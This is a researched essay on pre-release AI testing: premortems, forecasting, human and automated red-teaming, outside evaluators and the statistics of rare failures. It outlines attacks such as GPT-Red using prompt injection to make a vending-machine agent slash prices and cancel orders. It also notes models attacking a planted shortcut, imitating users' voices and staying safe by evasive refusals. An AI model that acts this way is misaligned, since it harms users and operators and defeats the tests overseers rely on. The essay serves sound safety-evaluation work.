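The largest study of premortems found that they made people less confident but no more likely to take steps to improve their results, such as doing research or changing a prediction. *Problems with Premortems* (2021), by Linnea Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, covers 2,345 people who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem, while others imagined success, imagined an unspecified outcome, or did nothing. The difference in confidence was largest between people who did the premortem and those who imagined success.

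They also blamed their imagined failures more on things they couldn't control, such as bad luck or the weather. An AI team with the same habit might write that unusually skilled criminals had attacked its email agent and leave out that it had tested the agent for only three days. Gandhi and her colleagues studied individuals, though, and someone predicting a basketball game has little power over it, while engineers can change the product they are criticising.

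In one set of timed field exercises, 52 army cadets worked in teams that used either a premortem or the standard military way of reviewing a plan. Teams that used a premortem committed fewer fouls, fixated less on one approach, and took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. These were short tasks with immediate results, unlike the release of an AI model.

General training in avoiding bias may help with a decision closer to a product launch. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gave 290 graduate students a single training session on confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The students worked on a business case before or after the training, depending on their timetable, without knowing that it was part of the study. The case was modelled on the launch of Challenger,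 the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Students who had already been trained were less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted their first hypothesis. However, the launch was imaginary, so they had nothing to lose by cancelling it, whereas a company may lose customers.

Practitioners are more enthusiastic about premortems than this record warrants. From 2002 to 2007, Miller led an outside red team that reviewed military concepts for the Pentagon. He and his co-author write that in a couple of dozen reviews, the red team and its sponsors always learned something new from the premortem. This is evidence that premortems produce ideas, but not that the Pentagon's plans improved.

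### Appointed critics and real dissenters

A team can also make one person responsible for raising objections. The decision researcher Jack Soll, whom Milkman interviews in *A checklist for making better decisions*, recommends a devil's advocate when a company can't easily test an idea by experiment.

In a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, Charles Schwenk (1990) found that people generally made better decisions when they received an expert's recommendation with a devil's advocate's critique than when they received the recommendation alone. The results were less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which one side defends a plan and the other defends a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. In experiments by David Schweiger and colleagues (1986), groups that used either method made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but their members were less satisfied and less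 willing to accept the final decision.

Schwenk compared devil's advocates with no criticism at all, while Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared them with people who really disagreed with their group. They tried several kinds of devil's advocate, varying what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. Groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of these devil's advocates. In related work from the same year, a devil's advocate even led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. People may find it easier to dismiss an objection if they think the speaker is only playing a part.

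Colleagues may discount what a developer's own red team says because the team was appointed to criticise. This should matter little when the red team has a working attack. If an email agent forwards a password-reset link whenever it reads a certain message, anyone at the company can repeat the test, so the tester's sincerity doesn't matter. It matters more when red-teamers argue that a flaw is serious enough to delay the launch, because their colleagues then have to decide whether to trust their judgment.

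The developer could therefore include people who sincerely doubt that the agent is ready, and invite objections from staff who aren't on the red team. A premortem can help find these people, since it asks everyone for reasons the plan could fail and makes it easier to voice doubts they already have. Schwenk's results suggest that an appointed critic is still better than none, and sincere dissenters may not have the skill or time to attack a model, so Nemeth's experiments don't show that the developer should abolish its appointed red team.

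### Forecasting from past projects

A premortem still relies on a team's imagination. Reference class forecasting uses records instead, and so puts the outside view into numbers. Flyvbjerg developed it from the work of Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky. It has three steps:

1. Choose a group of similar past projects, called the reference class.
2. Find out how their results compared with their plans.
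3. Use that spread of results to adjust the estimate for the new project.

Suppose the email team expects safety testing to take 20 days. To estimate the delay without having to know what will cause it, the company divides the time testing took by the time planned for each of its last ten releases. The ratios, in order, are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0 and 3.0. The median is 1.35, so the company should expect testing to take about 27 days. If it wants roughly an 80% chance of finishing on time, it should allow 34 days, because testing took no more than 1.7 times as long as planned in eight of the ten releases.

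The British government uses similar corrections for public projects. The Treasury's guidance draws on a review of 50 large projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald (2002). Under this guidance, planners start by adding 24% to the estimated capital cost of a standard building, or 200% to that of a project to develop new equipment. They can reduce the addition as they show that they have dealt with particular causes of overruns, to as little as 2% for the building and 10% for the equipment project.

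Flyvbjerg helped produce more detailed figures for transport in 2004. For a rail project, planners should add 40% to the basic cost to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to have an 80% chance. Consultants applied these figures to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a basic cost of £255 million and got £357 million and £400 million. The city's promoters had allowed £320 million. In 2014 the city opened a shorter route, which combined parts of two proposed lines and cost £776 million. The forecast can't be scored properly because the city didn't build the line as planned, but it was closer than the promoters' figure.

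Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) tested the method more systematically on records of real projects, and it predicted both cost and duration more accurately than the standard methods they compared it with. Buehler and colleagues, who studied students' late theses, also found that people can use the outside view without statistics. Students who only remembered how earlier assignments had gone were still too optimistic, but the bias disappeared when they also had to explain how the current assignment could follow the same pattern.

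Reference class forecasting also corrects for past underestimates, whether planners were sincerely optimistic or lying to get a project approved. But it mainly improves the forecast, and it can have unwanted effects on the project. Contractors who know that a railway's budget includes an extra 57% may find ways to spend it. Overruns against the budget would then shrink even though the railway cost just as much or more.

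### Choosing a reference class for a new model

A developer has to decide which past cases resemble its new model, and this choice can greatly change the forecast. Suppose the email agent's developer wants to estimate the chance that it will have to withdraw or restrict the agent within three months. It had to do this with two of its 20 earlier AI products (10%), which were mostly chatbots. Other companies have released six agents with access to people's private accounts and had to withdraw or restrict three (50%).

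The six agents are more like the new product, but the estimate from so few is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 12% to 88%, compared with 1% to 32% for the developer's own releases. No formula determines how much similarity to give up for a larger sample. A team that wants to launch will be tempted to choose the class with the lower figure, so it should choose its classes before looking up the results and give the decision-makers the figures for all of them.

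The choice of class matters even more for disasters that have never happened. Suppose that every release in a class has the same probability of causing a catastrophe, and that none has caused one so far. The highest probability that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophes is 0.3% for a class of 1,000 ordinary software launches and 9.5% for 30 releases of leading AI models. If the developer thinks the new model is dangerous because it can work unsupervised for days, and only three earlier models could do that, the class shrinks to three and the figure rises to 63%.

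These figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower. But they show that we can learn little about a new ability from a clean record, so a developer has to rely mostly on tests of the new model itself.

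## How people red-team a model before release

Three companies have described in detail how people red-team by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) explains how Anthropic paid 324 Americans to make its chatbots behave badly. OpenAI has used outside testers since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) sets out how the company works with them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that a dedicated team at Microsoft had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. The companies' own staff wrote all three accounts, though Ganguli and colleagues are frank about what went wrong.

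Red-teaming exercises follow roughly the same order. The organisers decide what harm to look for, choose testers, and give them a version of the model and instructions. The testers probe the model and record what it does. Someone grades the results, and the developer ranks the failures, fixes some of them and tests again. Programs can now do much of the probing, but people still decide what to look for and what counts as harm.

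### Stating what could go wrong, and for whom

Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the pharmacy assistant, one answer is the risk of an overdose to a child, posed by a tired parent who leaves out a unit. Another is the risk of codeine dependence to an adult customer, posed by the customer himself, who lies about his symptoms to get more.

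The developer's staff usually choose the first topics, because they have seen the early test results and know what the new model should be able to do. Outside testers then add to the list. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized science, hacking, and whether the model would act by itself or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading pictures and bias.

Microsoft's team starts with a possible harm and works backwards to what could cause it, because testers who start from a favourite attack may prove only that the attack works. The team considers what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that knows little chemistry may not need to be tested on whether it can help someone make chemical weapons. A model that is harmless as a writing assistant could be dangerous when a hospital uses it to summarise patients' records.

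The main danger at this stage is leaving something out. Bullwinkel and colleagues criticize most AI safety research for assuming a hostile user and overlooking accidents. Their team also plays ordinary users, including people in distress. They think a harmful answer is probably worse when someone gets it by accident than when an attacker deliberately elicits it.

### Experts and crowds

Ganguli and colleagues recruited most of their red-teamers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid those workers $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. Together, the red-teamers made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful.

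The crowd was less varied than its size suggests. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, or more than 600 each. Some workers reused one sentence with a couple of words changed, which was a quick way to earn money. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful computer code, although the models' training data included some code. Other workers asked how to make bombs or drugs, and Anthropic didn't know whether these workers could tell a dangerous answer from nonsense. Anthropic's staff also tried the models informally and found kinds of attack that worked but were missing from the crowd's data.

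Experts can fill some of these gaps. Microsoft's team called in specialists when it could not judge a model's answers itself, and it considers AI graders unreliable on medicine, hacking and weapons. But experts are expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access to a model gives testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. They also expect the need for expertise to grow, because fewer people will be able to judge the answers of more capable models.

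None of the three companies reports giving experts and a crowd the same model for the same number of hours, so their accounts don't show which group finds more problems for the money. A developer has reason to use both, because a crowd can supply thousands of questions that no specialist would think to ask, and a chemist can say whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous.

### How testers' backgrounds change the results

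The best evidence on testers' backgrounds comes from Google, where Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) ran an exercise called *STAR* with 225 testers and 8,360 conversations. In part of *STAR*, testers tried to make a chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes about people of a particular race or gender. Participants then judged conversations they had not taken part in.

Raters who belonged to the targeted group said the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while other raters seemed more likely to object when the chatbot didn't challenge a user's prejudiced remark.

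Belonging to the targeted group made no significant difference to how often a tester's attacks succeeded. In this exercise, people's backgrounds affected what they called harmful more than what they could get the chatbot to do. But Weidinger and colleagues told the testers whom to attack. Backgrounds may matter more when testers choose their own targets, because they first have to think of the harm.

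Professional training may also affect what people look for. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who had made or used collections of red-teaming prompts. All had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students, and only three worked in industry. Twenty thought of red-teaming as a search for successful attacks and cared about coverage. The other two treated it as detecting offensive or contradictory text, which they had done in earlier work on language. Two people are too few to prove anything about training, but a developer who recruits only computer scientists will probably miss some of what worries a nurse or a teacher.

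### Choosing the version to test

Testers may see a model long before it is finished or only after its release. Ahmad and colleagues describe four possibilities:

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model is beginning to be able to do | It is harder to use, may not show its full abilities, and is less safe than the version customers will get |
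| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests, and what further training has added to its abilities | It still differs in safety from the version customers will get |
| Before release, with safeguards on both the model and the product around it | Whether the product's filters and other protections work | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement that will follow release |
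| After release | How safe the product is in practice | People are already using it |

Testing too early can waste the testers' time, because the next version may be more capable or better protected, and testing too late leaves no time for changes. A developer could test twice, but each exercise costs money, and an unprotected version may need its own engineers to set up and run.

The developer also has to decide how much of the product to test. A customer's product contains filters, databases and ordinary software as well as a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in several of these parts. A team that tests only the model will miss such combinations and may report failures that the product's filters would have stopped.

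### Open-ended search and fixed lists

Instructions for testers usually cover what the model can do, which protections it has, which risks matter most and how to report a failure. They differ most in how much freedom they give testers. Ganguli and colleagues gave workers a few sample topics and asked them to be creative. The researchers considered mentioning computer code but didn't want to be too prescriptive, which may be why they saw no attacks involving code.

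Weidinger and colleagues gave testers much more specific instructions. A program combined up to five elements at random to tell each tester which rule to make the chatbot break, how hard to push, what use of the chatbot to imitate (such as searching for information or entertainment) and, for some rules, which group of people to target. The tester chose only the topic. When the researchers grouped the conversations by theme, they were no more tightly clustered than those from Anthropic's exercise or from a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, even though both of those had used looser instructions. Conversations from the looser exercises clustered around other subjects, such as help with crime or leaks of personal data. The three exercises used different people and models, so this was not a controlled experiment.

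The same comparison included 3,165 real conversations in which users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. About 30% of these concerned advice and recommendations, compared with at most 1.3% of the conversations in any of the three exercises. Some mismatch is expected because users also complain about useless but harmless answers. Even so, neither loose nor strict instructions led testers to the subjects that users complained about most.

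A fixed list makes it easier to compare two models and to show which risks the testers covered. It can also leave the testers with too few conversations for each case. Suppose the pharmacy chain lists eight harms, four kinds of customer and three levels of persistence. That makes 96 combinations, so 960 conversations allow only ten for each. If the assistant fails in 5% of conversations of one kind, the testers have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of seeing no failure in ten.

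A list also contains only the harms that its writers have thought of. Ganguli and colleagues asked reviewers to sort attacks into 20 categories, and "Other" was among the common choices. They suggest combining a list with free exploration. A developer could reserve part of the testers' time for exploration, then add what the testers find to the next list.

### Probing and recording

Some failures appear only after a long conversation. The crowdworkers' conversations with Anthropic's models mostly lasted one to four turns, while those in Google's exercise averaged about 16. Of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 had focused on single questions and answers. Such tests are quicker to run and grade, but they can't show whether the pharmacy assistant still takes the child's penicillin allergy into account ten messages after it was mentioned.

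How testers access the model also affects what they can find. Testers who use the ordinary product see what customers will see. An API lets them send many prompts quickly, and OpenAI has also built screens that show several answers side by side. Anthropic showed its workers two answers at every turn and asked them to choose the more harmful one, which gave them twice as many chances to catch a failure.

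OpenAI asks testers to record the whole exchange, the type of harm, how serious they think it is, and why. Testers should record failed attempts too, because a list of successes can't show how often an attack works. A criminal could use the records to get around a safeguard, so Ahmad and colleagues want strict control over who sees them.

Reading harmful material all day can also hurt the testers. Anthropic warned its workers in advance and let them choose their topics, and in surveys they mostly said they enjoyed the job. Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and access to mental health care.

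### Grading the answers

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic didn't define "harmful" for their workers. To see whether people agreed, the researchers had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks and compared those ratings with the original worker's. Agreement among the four was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. It rose to 0.49, still modest, when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure.

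Researchers often leave the grading to a program, but programs disagree as well. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition at all. The researchers then took eight automatic graders used in such papers and gave them identical answers from two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One of the researchers also graded the answers to one type of attack by hand. For that attack, two of the programs reached opposite conclusions about which model was weaker:

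| Grader | Llama 2: harmful answers | Llama 3: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |

The HarmBench program missed many of Llama 3's answers to requests for fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool had no category for misinformation, and it flagged some refusals because they mentioned bombs. The human grader's judgments aren't definitive either, since she was one person applying her own rules. The measured success rate also depended on the pass mark. With one program that scored answers from 1 to 5, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time if a 3 counted as success, and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

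Wording can also sway human graders. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's harm ratings for the same dangerous content differed by as much as 100 points when the phrasing changed. A developer should therefore write down what counts as harm before testing begins, and have experts check a sample of the grades.

Disagreement between graders can be useful if they explain their ratings. At Google, two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and gave reasons. If their ratings were two or more points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Some disputes were about the rules, such as whether a prejudiced character in a story counts as a violation. The company can settle such a question once and apply the answer to every later case.

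### Ranking, fixing and testing again

When a developer ranks failures, it has to consider how many people each one will affect as well as its grade. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a single harmful answer doesn't show how likely the model is to repeat it, or why the model gave it, so they sent each prompt 50 times when they tested an image generator for gender bias. For the pharmacy chain, a wrong dose for one child a month should rank above a rude joke every hour.

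Sometimes red-teamers find a problem that none of the company's rules cover. While testing GPT-4o, a model that can speak, red-teamers heard it unexpectedly imitate the user's voice. This could help fraudsters, and it was unpleasant for innocent users. OpenAI added protections and a test that detects when the model uses a voice other than the approved ones.

Often one team finds a model's risks and another fixes them. Microsoft's red team, for example, only identifies risks, and product teams develop the fixes. This keeps testers from judging their own work, but a finding can get lost between teams. Majumdar and colleagues want companies to track each finding and check that its fix works without creating a new problem.

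In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, the version of the model that was hardest to attack generated 16 answers and showed the tester only the two that a scoring program rated least harmful. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that this version tended to stay harmless by being evasive. A pharmacy assistant that refused to discuss doses would also do well against a red team, but it would be useless to parents.

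Microsoft tested and fixed its Phi-3 family of small models over several rounds. OpenAI turns some findings into automatic tests that it can rerun easily. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write many variations on the red-teamers' prompts, then checked whether the system refused or rewrote the forbidden ones. Such tests can miss problems because a model may learn to refuse familiar prompts and still answer a new version of the same request. To find out whether a fix works more generally, a developer needs testers who try something different.

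### When the organisation gets in the way

A red team can follow all these steps and still find that its own company doesn't want the results. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. They included technology company staff, contractors, university researchers and an expert on crisis management. Their average age was 26, two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Ren, Cheon and Li identified three obstacles, which they called resistance, mediocrity and inertia.

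Red-teaming meets resistance when it is the last step before launch. Eleven interviewees said testing came after engineers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and a delay. One tester said that on the fifth day his boss hinted that he should let the defenders win. Another team, testing weather-forecasting software, found it could shut down the sensors the system relied on. The managers, who had seen the attack work, were furious and ordered the team to stop, and the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

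Some organizations test a model just enough to satisfy a regulator. A specialist invited to test a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and checked whether the chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online shop said that her company aimed to be the second-worst in its industry on safety, because regulators would go after the worst. Such minimal testing can produce an excellent score while leaving most possible harms unexamined.

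Testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults where those colleagues have already built defences. Teams can also overlook problems when they rely on experts to speak for users. For example, psychologists helped to develop an AI therapy service, but their standard questionnaires confused or annoyed some users when an AI sent them.

Red teams also tended to be small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support.

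Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and conditions at American AI companies may be different. But resistance can arise wherever testing happens late and managers want to keep the launch date. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red-teaming early in development, when changes are easier to make, and studying real users to learn which harms they face.

### Testing the whole system and its setting

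Majumdar and colleagues extend the case for starting early to the whole life of an AI system. They want red-teaming at each of seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Attacking the model would be only a small part of the work. Lawyers, managers and subject experts would join engineers in questioning the plan, the data, the people involved and the setting where the system will operate.

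At the start, they would ask the pharmacy chain whether it needs AI at all or whether a clearer dosing chart would do, and have it state what the assistant must never do. At the design stage, they would ask whether parents might stop phoning the pharmacist, and how the assistant will show that it is unsure. Attacking the finished model would not answer any of these questions, and some of the answers could keep the chain from building the wrong product.

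The proposal has drawbacks. Before anyone has built the system, testers can't demonstrate a failure, so their objections are easier to dismiss. Early red-teaming is much like a premortem, which Majumdar and colleagues also recommend, and people may fail to act on the good ideas that either one produces. A company that sells a general-purpose model also can't study every setting where its customers will use it.

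A wider definition could also make the term easier to abuse. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed research and industry practice and found little agreement about what red-teaming covers or how to judge it. They accept the term as a broad label for useful work, but think that presenting red-teaming as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. If a meeting about assumptions counts as red-teaming, a company can say it has red-teamed a model that nobody attacked. The early questions are still worth asking, but the company should report them separately from its attacks on the model.

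### Time, access and independence for outside testers

Outside testers face less pressure from a developer's managers, but they depend on the developer for time and access. The time they get varies widely. OpenAI began recruiting experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, whereas Apollo Research had access to GPT-6 Astra for three days. In three days, a tester can rerun existing tests and look into a few surprises, but has little time to design tests for a new ability.

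Limited access can leave evaluators relying partly on what the developer tells them. In June, METR (2026) published a "preliminary evaluation" of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, based on remote use of the model, its knowledge of earlier models, and a little extra information from Anthropic. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 did so well that the tasks couldn't establish an upper limit to its abilities, and METR said it would need to develop harder ones. METR still concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgment relied partly on past trends and on what Anthropic had told it.

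In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators much closer access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. By 30 November, it had embedded evaluators from all three, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six members of the METR team have company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. It also cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

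Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example, although it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and was not a red-team exercise. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning.

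SE Gyges (2026) had already argued in September that the plan to embed evaluators would not work, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. He also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to refuse the audit.

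The objection about authority is the strongest. METR can publish criticism, but it can't stop a release, and Anthropic could end the arrangement after an unwelcome report. Ending it would attract attention, which gives METR some protection. A law guaranteeing access would protect evaluators more, although METR's staff would still be judging the work of people they know socially.

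## Automated attacks and the estimation of rare failures

The people Anthropic paid to attack its chatbots in 2022 made almost 39,000 attempts, but a program can make far more. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had a model write 100,000 inputs about each of 19 dangerous substances, or 1.9 million in all. Yet people send the leading models billions of messages a day, so even an automated test covers a tiny fraction of the inputs a model will receive after release. Developers therefore need statistics as well as attacks, to estimate from the tested inputs how the model will behave on the untested ones.

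### How an automated attacker works

Automated red-teaming runs in a loop. An attacker, usually a language model, writes an input, and the target, the model under test, answers it. A grader scores the answer, and the attacker uses the score to choose its next input. Against the pharmacy assistant, the attacker might write questions from parents while the grader compares each recommended dose with the official one. When a question that omits a unit leads the assistant to recommend an overdose, the attacker writes more like it, and the results soon show which medicines and body weights the assistant gets wrong.

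The basic strategy is to prompt one language model to write inputs that may bring out a particular behaviour in another. Ethan Perez and colleagues described an early version in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Jones and colleagues used a simple form in which the attacking model wrote each input independently and never saw the other model's answers. This method searches a wide range of inputs but can't use failed attempts to improve later ones.

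OpenAI trained its current attacker, GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defending models (*GPT‑Red*, 2026). For each scenario, OpenAI specified what the attacker controlled, such as the body of an email or part of a web page, and what would count as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward for making a defender fail. Defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they couldn't earn it by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

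OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on prompt-injection scenarios that it had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red also attacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and got it to slash prices and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is a real improvement, but it may not carry over to attackers whose attacks weren't used in training. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI therefore took half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test from a held-out attacker, one whose attacks it had not used to make training data. In another test, held-out attackers conversed with Astra and adjusted their strategy to its answers.

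When developers build a jailbreak test from attacks that worked on earlier models, those models are bound to do badly on it, so comparisons with newer models need some care. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem with the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card.

Astra passes the conversational test only if it withstands all *n* of an attacker's attempts. This is a strict standard, because a model that resists 99% of independent attempts has only a 37% chance of withstanding 100 of them. In OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in outside material, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on average, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If every attempt had the same 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would need about 330 tries for an even chance of getting through. If the failures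 instead cluster in a few scenarios, an attacker will succeed quickly in those and rarely in the others, so the average alone doesn't show how many attempts the model is likely to withstand.

### Checking what the attacker finds

An attacker that adapts to a grader will also adapt to the grader's mistakes. If a grader flags harmless answers that mention explosives, the attacker may learn to elicit thousands of them. This is a practical problem, because the graders that Wan and colleagues compared differed on which of two models was weaker.

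One remedy is to judge apparent successes again. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Five other models re-examined every apparent success, which counted only if at least four of them agreed. This removes false alarms but can't recover harmful answers that the first grader missed, so a developer also needs to check a sample of the apparent failures.

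A raw count of successful attacks can mislead even when the grader judges each one correctly, because an attacker can exploit one weakness with a thousand rewordings of the same prompt. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore counts unique weaknesses found per unit of time. It also measures how severe they are, how many categories of threat they cover, how much they differ from known attacks, and whether they recur in independent trials. Experts audit a sample of the findings for false alarms.

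### What a clean test proves

Sometimes the attacker finds nothing. Astra, for example, never attacked the planted shortcut that GPT-5.6 Sol had often attacked. OpenAI warns that this result is limited evidence about other tasks, because the test involved just two planted services and unusually hard puzzles. A clean result can also be luck, though this is less likely in a larger test.

If a failure has probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of a clean test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves reasonably plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

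(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials would be less than 5%.

In OpenAI's example, a failure occurs once in ten million conversations and the developer samples one million, so the sample will probably be clean. A clean sample would give an upper bound on the failure rate of three in a million, thirty times the true rate. A product with ten million conversations a day would have about one such failure a day, but the developer could rule out only rates above thirty a day. The developer would have to test thirty million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

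Public tests are much smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a run with no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, puts an upper bound of one in 174 on the failure rate. With 2,100 prompts and no failures, the bound falls to one in 701.

Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model fails either at some unacceptable rate or half as often. A clean test is more likely at the lower rate. Dividing its probability at the lower rate by its probability at the higher rate gives the factor by which a clean result should raise the odds that the model is the safer one.

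| Unacceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed to double the odds of the safer rate | Clean trials needed to raise them tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

A clean run of 520 prompts is strong evidence against a failure that would occur once in 100 trials if the model had it. For a failure that would occur once in 1,000, the same run raises the odds that it is absent by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that critics who call such tests worthless are right only about rare failures. For the rarest, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of running bigger tests.

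Kaur adds that when the unacceptable rate is one in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a run with one failure. This is true, but a model with that rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also suggests that the model is the safer kind. A single reproducible failure does prove that the model is capable of the behaviour, and no number of clean trials can prove that it isn't.

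### What counts as a trial

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but test prompts often come in families that share a template, and a model that resists one prompt in a family will probably resist the others. The usual correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average family size and *ρ* measures how similar the results are within a family, from 0 to 1. With families of 25 and a *ρ* of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound rises from about 0.6% to about 2%.

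Adaptive attacks are even easier to miscount. Kaur considers an expert who sends 100 messages, basing each on the last answer, to have run one trial. A second trial requires someone to start again without knowing what happened in the first. One good campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose an attacker would break 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed attack is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. A fixed test for a one-in-1,000 failure would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a failure, to provide equally strong evidence.

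If the same attacker would also break 85% of acceptable models, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unacceptable one. These numbers are Kaur's illustrations, but they show why an attacker's success rate alone is a poor guide to the value of a clean result. A developer can measure part of what it needs by trying the attacker on a model known to have the dangerous ability, perhaps a helpful-only version. According to Kaur, companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attackers succeed against them.

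None of this helps if the test inputs differ from the ones people will send. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Most users aren't attackers, so this doesn't mean the prompts are poor attacks. A fair comparison would use real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection.

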